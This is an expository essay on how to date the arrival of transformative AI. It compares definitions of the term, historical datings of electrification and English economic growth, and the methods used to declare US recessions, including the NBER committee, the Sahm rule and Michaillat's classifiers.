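# Dating the Arrival of Transformative AI: Metrics, Break Tests and Criteria

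## What transformative AI means and what there is to date

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Farming took people from hunting and gathering to large settled civilizations. Mechanized manufacturing brought population growth and an unprecedented rise in living standards. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adopted the term in 2016, and economists, forecasters and AI companies have since used it, though not always with the same meaning.

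Many of these people want to know whether the change has begun and, if so, when. They disagree about what would count as the change, and the statistics that might show it move at different times. A large economic shift can also be under way for years before anyone can tell it from an ordinary period of strong growth.

### The main definitions

Holden Karnofsky wrote the founding text for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition and a long one. The short one covers AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. AI meets the long definition if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

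- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, which people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of world wages.
- A technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

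Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the long definition would quite likely meet the short one, but wrote that neither strictly implies the other. For example, a government could keep an AI that can do half of all jobs off the market, in which case no transition would follow. Both definitions also allow for AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

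Readers kept underestimating how large a change Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On that chart, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, or the later waves of invention labeled the second and third industrial revolutions. By this standard, an AI that mattered only as much as electricity would not count as transformative.

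Other writers set the bar at changes on the scale of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, tried to clear up the confusion by separating three levels. The change is practically irreversible at every level, but the levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how large the change is for the time it takes). "Narrowly transformative AI" changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" reaches most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative AI" does that and also causes radical changes in the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The paper's first version distinguished only the electricity level from the industrial-revolution level. Karnofsky's "transformative AI"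 corresponds to the radical level, so a claim that transformative AI has arrived can be true under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but false under his.

Some definitions replace the historical comparison with a number. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines the term as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. The survey built on this definition covered feasibility rather than replacement. In 2018 the researchers asked attendees at three AI conferences when it would be *feasible* for AI to do given shares of the tasks that people do for pay, and 164 of them completed the questionnaire. The median answer was that AI could already do 21.5% of such tasks and had even odds of reaching 50% within ten years. These answers cannot be about replacement, because AI had plainly not replaced a fifth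 of human work in 2018.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers a hiring test, which he credits to others. In an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he describes an employer who takes on an agent for one or three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed the "economic Turing test" for that job. Mann would repeat the test over a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. He considers AI transformative once machines pass for about 50% of jobs, weighted by money.

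Mann adds that the exact threshold matters little, but the weights matter more than he allows. Suppose clerks earn $60 of every $100 in wages and nurses earn $40. An AI that passes the test for clerks then covers 60% of wages. A few years later, competition from the AI has cut the clerks' total pay to $10, while the nurses' has risen to $60. On the new weights the same AI covers $10 in $70, or 14%, and no longer qualifies. Karnofsky avoided this by fixing the basket at 2016, but a fixed basket becomes outdated. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal note in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. A percentage of "all work" therefore means little unless it specifies which year's work is being measured.

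Other definitions use economic thresholds. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks), lists definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later settled on productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Profit is the easiest of these measures to check but the least closely tied to transformation, since one firm can become very profitable while the rest of society stays much the same.

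### Capability and effect

Some of these definitions describe what a system can do. They include Karnofsky's test of 2016 jobs, Mann's hiring test and the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The rest, including Karnofsky's short definition and the figures for profits, growth and productivity, describe what happens to society. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same distinction, using "transformative AI" mostly for outcomes and "artificial general intelligence" for the technology.

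In practice people, including economists, often use "transformative AI" to mean a level of capability rather than its effects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, recount how they asked the authors at a September 2025 conference to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow. This treats transformative AI as a cause and leaves open whether it transforms anything. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also start from paths of AI capability and calculate output, wages and unemployment from them. In their modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, an effect far smaller than that of the industrial revolution.

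Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition falls on both sides of the line. Their levels concern changes to society, but they define each level by AI's *potential* to cause the change because, they argue, nobody can be certain of the effect in advance. This is reasonable for planning but awkward for dating, because the potential exists before society has changed.

Once the two families are apart, there are three dates to find:

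- The **capability date**, when a sufficiently capable system exists.
- The **onset date**, when its effects on society begin, as people judge it in retrospect.
- The **declaration date**, when the evidence is good enough to announce that onset.

Muehlhauser also mentions that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution could be more or less "locked in" before it happens. The moment of lock-in might matter more than any of the three, but nobody could observe it at the time, and historians might argue about it indefinitely.

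Karnofsky's short definition does not distinguish between these dates. It identifies a system by its later effects, as "the spark that started the fire" identifies a spark. The spark comes first, but nobody can describe it that way until there is a fire. The long definition also identifies a system this way wherever it relies on a technology that people ultimately credit with the transition. An AI could therefore have existed for years before anyone could call it transformative.

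Two imaginary cases show how far apart the dates can be. In one, a company builds an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely on a computer, but hardly anyone uses it. In the other, no AI system can do anything remarkable, and all of them together could not take over half of paid work, but every firm, school and government office uses AI constantly and reorganizes around it.

| Definition | Could do all remote work, hardly used | Modest systems, used everywhere |
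|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short definition | Not yet, though hindsight may change the answer | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| Karnofsky, tasks of 2016 | Yes, if remote work earned over half of 2016 wages | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | Yes, on its potential | Yes, if measures of human progress change radically |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, half of useful work replaced | No | No |
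| Mann's economic Turing test | Yes, if remote jobs carry half the money | No |
| $100 billion in profits | No | Possibly |

An AI remote worker could plausibly exist and go unused. Agrawal and colleagues summarize work by the economist Ben Jones, who argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. Another paper in their volume adds that managers are slow to use a new supply of genius because they designed most workflows not to need it. If the remote worker went unused, the capability date would have passed before the onset date. Anyone who announced then that transformative AI had arrived would be forecasting that the effects will follow. Mann makes that forecast openly. He calls institutions "sticky" and expects change to be slow, but holds that once machines can do the work "it's the start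 of a new era". He may well be right, but a ban, a high price or a lack of electricity could falsify his forecast.

Electric power is a precedent for the case of modest systems used everywhere. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, recounts that American factories could have electric motors and lighting by the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced steam engines with electric ones and left the rest of the factory unchanged. Growth came when they redesigned their layouts around power that could be delivered anywhere on the floor. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that wider use of existing surveillance or drone technology could likewise change policing or warfare irreversibly, with no further technical advance. A definition based on capability cannot date such changes,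 because no system reaches the required threshold.

Effect definitions are therefore the better choice for dating a transition, but using them means learning the date late. Funders and regulators who want warning have good reason to track the capability date as well, provided they do not record it as the onset.

### Indicators, thresholds and breaks

People infer a transition from indicators, which are measured series, rather than observing it directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list 19 kinds of indicator in seven groups: resources that go into AI, such as computing power and energy; technical progress, such as test scores; production, including productivity, wages and jobs; financial markets; the rise and fall of industries; the distribution of income; and gaps between countries. They do not expect any single indicator to have a sharp boundary at which transformative AI begins.

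A leading indicator moves before the thing it signals, and a lagging indicator moves after. Share prices and interest rates can lead because they reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Productivity usually lags. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the date in question, so a test score that lags the capability date by a month may lead the onset date by a decade.

There are also two ways to read a series. One is to fix a threshold in advance and wait for the series to cross it. The other is to look for a structural break, a lasting change in how the series behaves. The two methods can give opposite answers. If an economy's output per hour has grown 1.5% a year for decades and then starts to grow 3% a year, the series has a clear break but never reaches a threshold of 5% growth. If the share of paid tasks that AI can do rises steadily from 30% by two percentage points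 a year, it reaches a threshold of 50% after ten years without a structural break.

The declaration date differs from the onset date because breaks take time to detect. Suppose productivity growth averages 1.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the average then rises to 2.5%. A single year at 2.5% would be well within normal variation. The standard error of an average over *n* independent years is 1.5/√*n* points, so the one-point rise equals two standard errors only when *n* reaches 9. An onset in 2030 would therefore be declared in about 2039. If the average rose by three points instead, one year of data would be enough. An explosive transition would thus be recognized quickly, while one that starts gently could go unrecognized for most of a decade. Detection would be harder in practice, because an observer would not know which year to start counting from and would have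 to use figures that statistical offices later revise.

### Productivity and the labor share

Three economic measures come up constantly in arguments about the onset date. The simplest is labor productivity:

labor productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

"Real" means adjusted for inflation. Suppose an economy produces $1,000,000 of output in 20,000 hours of work, or $50 an hour. If real output rises 4% the next year and hours rise 1%, output per hour becomes $1,040,000 ÷ 20,200, or $51.49, a gain of about 3%.

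That gain can have several sources. Sytsma divides it into better labor quality (more skill or experience), capital deepening (more or better equipment per hour of work) and total factor productivity, or TFP, which is whatever remains. Economists compute TFP growth as a residual:

TFP growth = output growth − *α* × capital growth − (1 − *α*) × labor growth

Here *α* is the share of income going to the owners of capital, and labor growth includes growth in both hours and skill. In the example, *α* is 0.4, the capital stock grows 5%, and skill adds 0.5 percentage points to the 1% growth in hours. TFP growth is then 4 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1.5, or 1.1%. The 3% gain in labor productivity breaks down into 1.6 points from capital deepening, 0.3 from labor quality and 1.1 from TFP.

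The difference between the two measures matters for AI because companies are building so much equipment for it. If capital had grown 7.75% in the example and output had grown as before, TFP growth would have been zero, but labor productivity would still have risen 3%. An economist using output per hour could then date an onset where one using TFP saw none. Sytsma regards TFP as the better guide to lasting technological change and warns that a temporary surge of investment can mislead. But measured TFP can fall just as firms lay the groundwork for later growth, because national accounts treat much of firms' spending on developing AI models, redesigning processes and retraining staff as a running cost rather than investment.

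The labor share measures how output is divided:

labor share = total compensation of workers ÷ total output

If workers in the example earn $600,000 of the $1,000,000, the labor share is 60%. Dividing both figures by hours gives the same ratio, $30 of pay to $50 of output per hour. The share therefore changes only when real hourly pay and productivity grow at different rates. Productivity rose about 3% in the example, so if real hourly pay rises only 1%, to $30.30, the labor share falls to 58.9%. An AI that doubled everyone's output and wages would transform the economy without changing the labor share.

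### Why the date matters

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of terms for advanced AI, uses "governance misspecification" to describe a law's reliance on a proxy that stops tracking the law's purpose. For example, American export controls in the 1990s set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as chips improved. A law that took effect on the arrival of transformative AI would have the same problem, with a much vaguer trigger than a computer's speed.

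Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the working definition of general intelligence also determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that the announcement affects company valuations, regulation and contractual rights. The people best placed to write the definition often have a stake in whether it is met. For example, according to press reports that METR cites, the $100 billion profit figure came from Microsoft and OpenAI.

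Forecasts need a date before anyone can score them. In May 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. That forecast falls due in 2036, and under the long definition, an AI that could do a remote worker's job might fulfill it even if nobody used it. AI researchers' forecasts can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey that asked when machines would reach high-level intelligence and, in a question worded to be logically equivalent, when they would outperform humans at all jobs. The median answers were 45 years and 120 years. Aguilera Briones cites more recent medians that are still 69 years apart, 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of that gap may reflect a belief that society will be slow to adopt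 what machines can do, and some may come from the phrasing, but the medians alone cannot show how much each contributes.

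## How historians have dated earlier economic transformations

Historians know that earlier economic transformations happened and have figures from long before and long after them, but they still disagree about when each one began. Reasonable dates run from 1882 to about 1919 for electricity in the United States, and from the thirteenth century or earlier to about 1800 for economic growth in England. Poor records explain some of that spread, but much of it would remain even with perfect records, because scholars are measuring different things.

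### Electricity and the one-percent rule

The opening of a power station is the easiest event to date. On September 4, 1882, Thomas Edison's company began supplying customers from Pearl Street in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of how American factories distributed power, dates the first use of electricity to drive machinery to 1883. Neither event changed much at the time. In 1889 electric motors still supplied only about 15,000 of the nearly 6 million horsepower in American manufacturing, roughly a quarter of 1%.

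In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity with information technology as general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving and make other inventions easier. They wanted a date that did not depend on picking a famous event, so they dated the start of each technology's era to when it reached 1% diffusion in the median sector.

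For electricity, they measured diffusion by the share of an industry's horsepower that came from electric motors. They took the median share across 15 manufacturing industries at roughly ten-year intervals, then drew a straight line between the medians for 1890 and 1900. The line reaches 1% in 1894. (If the median had been 0.4% in 1890 and 1.9% in 1900, for example, the line would rise 0.15 percentage points a year and reach 1% after four years.) Using the median stops a few early adopters from setting the date, which matters because printing and publishing alone had over a quarter of all motor capacity in 1889.

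By the same rule, Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of information technology to 1971, when computers, related equipment and software reached 1% of the capital stock in the median sector of the 62 they studied.

They acknowledge that the 1% threshold is a convention, adopted "whether or not this is actually the 'right' percentage" because it gives both eras a common standard. It also coincides with two milestones, the first hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls, which they date to 1894, and Intel's first microprocessor, which they date to 1971. This match gives the threshold only limited support, because they could have picked other milestones, including some they name, such as Pearl Street and the mainframe computers that predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. They do not derive the 1% from anything, so a reader cannot tell whether they chose it to fit the milestones.

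The 1% threshold also marks a much later point in the spread of computers than in the spread of electricity. Electric motors eventually provided about 80% of the power that drove machinery, while computers and software still made up less than a tenth of the capital stock in the early 2000s. Basing the rule on the earliest or latest adopters, rather than the median sector, could move the date by a decade or more. By 1975 six of the 62 sectors already had more than 5% of their capital in information technology, but some others adopted it in earnest only after 1985.

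### Productivity and the long delay

Productivity data give a much later date for electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Trend growth in labor productivity also rose, from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. Those two periods leave out the war years, so the comparison can date the upturn only to about 1919, and the upturn could have come a few years earlier.

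The improvement was unusually broad. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, which had already done exceptionally well in the 1910s. David and Wright conclude that this growth was what the economist Arnold Harberger called "yeast", in which a common cause raises productivity everywhere, rather than "mushrooms", in which productivity rises in scattered places for unrelated reasons. The gains were smaller outside manufacturing. Total factor productivity rose 76% over the decade in manufacturing but only 22% in the private domestic economy as a whole and 14% in farming, so an economist with only the national figure would have seen a much weaker signal.

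Paul David's 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, attributed the delay to the slow electrification of factories. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, he was using electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Devine's history describes how factories electrified. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. The early adopters that merely replaced the engine with a motor kept all the shafts. Many manufacturers then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The shafts disappeared only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor.

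Unit drive let firms redesign their layouts. Without heavy shafts overhead, a plant could occupy a single floor in a lighter building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the production steps and alter one department without shutting down the rest. But a firm usually had to build a new plant to get these benefits, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which it did after about 1914 as regional utilities built large central stations. Once investment picked up in the 1920s, electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Devine's figures show how much the new plants mattered. Output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

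David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to the general price level, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that electrification and these labor market changes reinforced each other, since electrified plants benefited more from steady, experienced workers. They have some evidence that electricity contributed, because capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most. Productivity turned upward in 1919, but without the change in the labor market, electricity might have produced a smaller or later surge.

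Jovanovic and Rousseau found a similar delay in both of their eras. Output per hour across the American economy grew more slowly after each technology arrived than in the decades just before. Growth picked up in about 1918 for electricity and about 1997 for information technology, 24 and 26 years after each reached 1% diffusion. The similarity rests on only two cases and on a starting point that Jovanovic and Rousseau chose by convention.

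Slower growth is also a poor sign that a new technology has arrived. New methods can reduce output while firms learn to use them, as several of the models that Jovanovic and Rousseau review predict. But the slowdown that people associate with computers began more than a decade before 1971, and economists disagreed about how much of it computers caused. Productivity data alone would have given no reason to date anything to 1894 or 1971.

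### When growth began in England

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) reviews the main dates proposed for the start of economic growth in England. The traditional date is around 1800, with the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Harley later lowered the estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution, which implied that Britain was richer by 1750 than previously thought and must have started growing earlier. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the growth of cities to argue that western Europe began to pull ahead around 1500. Broadberry and colleagues found slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270, where their series starts. Kremer, using world population data, found very slow growth over hundreds of thousands of years.

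Bouscasse and colleagues ask when productivity began to grow, and they infer the answer from real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. They start from the idea that land is fixed. As the number of workers rises, each has less land to work with, an extra worker adds less output, and wages fall. In their simplest model, where employers compete for workers, the real wage is

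*W* = (1 − *α*) × *A* × (*Z* ÷ *L*)^*α*

*A* is productivity, *Z* is land, *L* is labor, and *α* measures how strongly crowding reduces wages. Taking logarithms, written in lowercase, gives

*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

where *φ* is a constant that includes the fixed amount of land. Anyone who knows wages, population and *α* can then solve for productivity: *a* = *w* − *φ* + *αl*.

To find *α*, they used the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because Parliament had capped wages in 1351. The ratio of the change in wages to the change in population gave an *α* of 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity does not change.

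The main result can be seen without much statistics. Plague roughly halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Wages then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which in this model requires productivity growth. For example, if population rises 20% and wages rise 10%, productivity must have risen about 25%.

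In the preferred version of their model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimated the date of the first break, allowing any decade from 1550 to 1800, and found 1600 the most likely. But they fixed the second break at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution and let the data determine only its size. The date of the first break is still uncertain in the simple model, which puts the probability that it came before 1680 at only 73%, though the fuller versions strongly favor 1600. Other researchers, using employment data, offer some support for the 1600 date. They found that the share of workers in agriculture began its long decline at about the same time.

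In his *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"* (2023), the economist James Robinson asks whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive markets in this period. If employers could hold wages below what workers produced, wages would be a poor guide to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that a constant gap would change only *φ*. A gap that shrank as labor markets became freer would look like productivity growth, but they expect the error to be small if it shrank slowly. That seems right, but the argument is weaker if labor markets changed quickly around 1600.

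### How large the break in 1810 was

The size of the second break depends on how land is treated. Before steam power, most energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which need land. Coal removed that limit. England and Wales used 84 petajoules of coal in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, by which time coal supplied over nine-tenths of their energy. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let land's importance in production, *α*, fall after 1760. They could estimate the fall because land rents rose only modestly while population and capital grew very rapidly. In the full model, which includes capital, *α* drops from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

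Holding *α* fixed gives much higher estimates of productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution: 16% a decade after 1810, or 19% in the simplest version of the model, which leaves out capital. With *α* fixed, rapid population growth should have pushed wages down sharply. Wages actually rose, so in the model productivity must have grown very fast to make up the difference. A lower *α* reduces the productivity growth needed. If population grows 15% and wages grow 8% in a decade, the wage equation implies that productivity rose 19% with an *α* of 0.7, but only 13% with an *α* of 0.3. The falling importance of land also raises labor's share of output, which lifts wages even when output per worker stays the same. Together, these two effects lower the estimate to 5%.

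Bouscasse and colleagues treat the choice between the two figures as a matter of how detailed a model one wants, since the shift from land to coal can count either as productivity growth or as a separate structural change. But the choice determines how large the break appears. With land's importance fixed, productivity growth rises from 3% a decade to 16%, more than fivefold. In their preferred version, it rises from 2% to 5%, and the uncertainty ranges for those two rates overlap. Compared with the two centuries before it, the Industrial Revolution would pass Brynjolfsson and colleagues' three-to-five-times test for transformative AI on the first set of figures and fail it on the second.

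The estimates also changed a good deal between drafts. The 2021 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and then a "rapid acceleration" to 18%. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022), in slides also titled *When Did Growth Begin?*, gave 3% from 1600 and a "slight increase" to 4% from 1760. Every version dated the start of growth to 1600, but the estimated acceleration during the Industrial Revolution was large in the 2021 abstract, slight in the 2022 slides and in between in the published article.

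### Clark's series and the evidence of wages

The economic historian Gregory Clark produced the most comprehensive earlier series of English productivity, which shows it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues instead estimate a gain of 95% between 1500 and 1850, and Robert Allen's figures imply a gain of 162% for agriculture alone. Clark wrote that the swings in his series, if they were not measurement error, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations in the performance of the preindustrial economy".

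Clark measured productivity growth by averaging changes in real wages, land rents and the return on capital, weighting each by its share of income. This is sound in principle, because if an economy gets more output from the same inputs, the people who supply those inputs must earn more on average. A plague makes workers scarce and land plentiful, so after the Black Death wages should have risen and rents should have fallen. If wages and rents have equal weight, a 20% rise in one and a 20% fall in the other leave measured productivity about the same. But Clark's rents do not fall after the Black Death, and with flat rents the same rise in wages looks like a 10% gain in productivity. This makes the fifteenth century look highly productive, so growth after 1600 does little more than return productivity to its earlier level.

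Rents explain only part of the difference. Clark also weights land, labor and capital differently from Bouscasse and colleagues, and his 2010 series contained an error that lowered productivity by about 22% between 1540 and 1550. His 2016 version corrects the error but still shows almost no net gain. The newer estimates are more believable, because medieval rents are hard to measure and Clark had to guess many of the quantities behind his weights, but they depend more on the model being right. The two sides are closer on timing than on levels. Robinson notes that Clark places the turn in the 1630s or 1640s, only a few decades after 1600. Clark's figures show a recovery after that turn, while the newer ones show growth England had not seen before.

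A historian who dated the transformation by workers' real wages would place it about two centuries later than one who dated it by productivity. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was growing, and rose sharply only after 1800. In other wage series, the rise starts a few decades later. Friedrich Engels argued that capitalists had kept the gains from productivity growth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues argue that population growth held wages down, but the date is the same under either explanation.

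The dates in the table can all be right at once, because each marks a different change.

| Event | Metric | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification, United States | First commercial central power station | 1882 |
| Electrification, United States | 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry | 1894 |
| Electrification, United States | Faster productivity growth in manufacturing | About 1919 |
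| Information technology, United States | 1% of capital in the median sector | 1971 |
| Information technology, United States | Faster growth in output per hour | About 1997 |
| Industrial growth, England | Productivity begins to grow | About 1600 |
| Industrial growth, England | Productivity growth speeds up | 1810, by assumption |
| Industrial growth, England | Real wages rise sharply | After 1800 |

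## How committees declare recessions, and what that offers for AI

Economists date recessions within months or a couple of years, and in the United States one committee does it. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, published its first business cycle dates in 1929 and created its Business Cycle Dating Committee in 1978. The government compiles no dates of its own, so the press, policymakers and most researchers treat the committee's as official. Announcing the onset of transformative AI would similarly require reading several imperfect statistics and deciding whether the economy had entered a new state.

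### How the committee chooses a month

The committee looks for turning points. A peak is the month in which economic activity stops rising and begins a significant decline, and a trough is the month in which it starts a sustained rise. By convention, a recession begins in the month after the peak and ends in the month of the trough. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a page of questions and answers, the members consult six monthly series:

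- real personal income, leaving out government transfers
- payroll employment outside farming
- employment as households report it in a survey
- real consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for price changes
- industrial production

The members find the high and low points of each series and compare its behavior with earlier recessions. The series often turn at different times. *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (Romer and Romer 2019), a history by two committee members, mentions an NBER researcher who checked 11 measures of activity to date the 1973 peak. Five peaked in November 1973, three earlier, and three nearly a year later.

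The committee settles these conflicts by judgment, because it has no fixed rule about which series count or how much. In July 2003 it had to decide whether the 2001 recession had ended. Real GDP was 3.3% above its old peak, but employment had not begun to recover. The committee gave more weight to GDP, as the broadest measure, and put the trough in November 2001. It can also use data that it normally gives little weight. The employment survey for March 2020 covered the middle of the month, before most of the layoffs, so the committee used weekly claims for unemployment insurance to see what happened afterward.

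The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A downturn must show some depth, diffusion and duration, but an extreme result on one of these criteria can partly make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, from a peak in February to a low in April, but unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in that time. The committee judged the fall so deep and widespread that it counted as a recession however short it proved to be.

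The financial press often uses a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. The committee rejects this rule partly because GDP is only one measure of activity. Even when it separately dates recessions by quarter, the committee gives equal weight to gross domestic income, which measures the same output through the incomes people earn from it. The two-quarter rule also ignores the depth of a decline, so two falls of 0.1% would qualify, and it cannot date a recession to a particular month.

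Revisions to GDP can also change the rule's answer, as they did twice for 2001. In January 2002, the published figures gave no clear sign of a recession. By the end of that year, revised figures showed three straight quarters of decline in 2001, according to research cited in Michaillat's *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025). The NBER now lists 2001 as a recession without two consecutive quarters of decline.

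### How long the committee waits

The committee waits until it has no doubt that a turning point occurred, and it allows time for the standard data revisions. Its announcements since 1978 have come 4 to 12 months after peaks and 8 to 21 months after troughs.

| Peak | Months to announcement | Trough | Months to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
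| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

On average, the committee announces peaks about 7 months after they occur and troughs about 15 months after. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun. Troughs take longer partly because the committee has to be confident that any new downturn would be a separate recession rather than a continuation of the old one. The lag for troughs is probably the better guide for AI, since the start of a transformation would also be an upturn.

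A more formal procedure would not necessarily be faster. Japan's official daters put more emphasis on a single composite index, and they took an average of 26.5 months to announce the last six peaks, according to Sikand and Zhang (2026) in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*.

The American committee has never changed a date after announcing it. NBER researchers did revise dates before 1978, mostly by a month or so, though in 1975 they moved one trough from August to May 1954. The lack of revisions since then suggests that waiting to announce dates works, but it does not prove that every date is right. Romer and Romer saw good reasons to re-examine the dates since the Great Depression. They had stronger doubts about the earlier dates, which Wesley Mitchell and his colleagues set in the 1920s from written accounts of business conditions and a few indexes.

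The definition of a recession has changed much less than the statistics used to date one. In 1961 the NBER's preferred indicators still included wholesale prices and output in current dollars, both of which inflation can push up during a recession. They also included the unemployment rate, which the committee no longer uses for dating because it can start rising before a recession begins and keep rising after it ends. It rose from 4.4% to 5.0% in the months before the December 2007 peak, and it kept rising for 15 months after the March 1991 trough.

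### Rules in place of judgment

Many economists have tried to avoid the wait with a rule that anyone can apply each month. The best known is the Sahm rule, which Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the past year. If the lowest average was 3.8%, for example, the rule signals a recession once the average reaches 4.3%.

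The rule detects American recessions an average of 2.7 months after they start, and 7 months at worst, according to one estimate that Michaillat quotes. But Sikand and Zhang list false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959, and the rule gave another during the labor market slowdown of 2023–2024. In Japan, where unemployment moves much less, the same threshold detects only 4 of 11 recessions. A threshold that suits one economy may be useless in another, so one taken from nineteenth-century Britain may not work for AI.

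Michaillat, in a version of the paper dated October 2026, uses a computer to search for better rules. The data are monthly unemployment and job vacancy rates, which go back to 1929 and cover 15 recessions. Statistical offices barely revise either series. Michaillat smooths and combines the two series in 95,832 ways to produce candidate indicators. The most successful kind is the smaller of the rise in unemployment from its recent low and the fall in vacancies from their recent high, so both have to move before the indicator does.

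Michaillat then tries 10,000 thresholds on each indicator and keeps only the "perfect" classifiers, those that would have caught all 15 recessions with no false alarm. Only 1,028 of the indicators yield one, and none of these uses unemployment alone. Each perfect classifier has a lower threshold, below which it would have given a false alarm, and an upper one, above which it would have missed a recession. Between the two, the probability of a recession rises in a straight line:

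probability = (indicator − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold)

The classifier Michaillat now uses has thresholds of 0.47 and 0.53 percentage points. If unemployment has risen 0.60 points and vacancies have fallen 0.50, the indicator is 0.50 and the recession probability is 0.03 ÷ 0.06, or 50%. The probability cannot fall until the indicator returns to zero.

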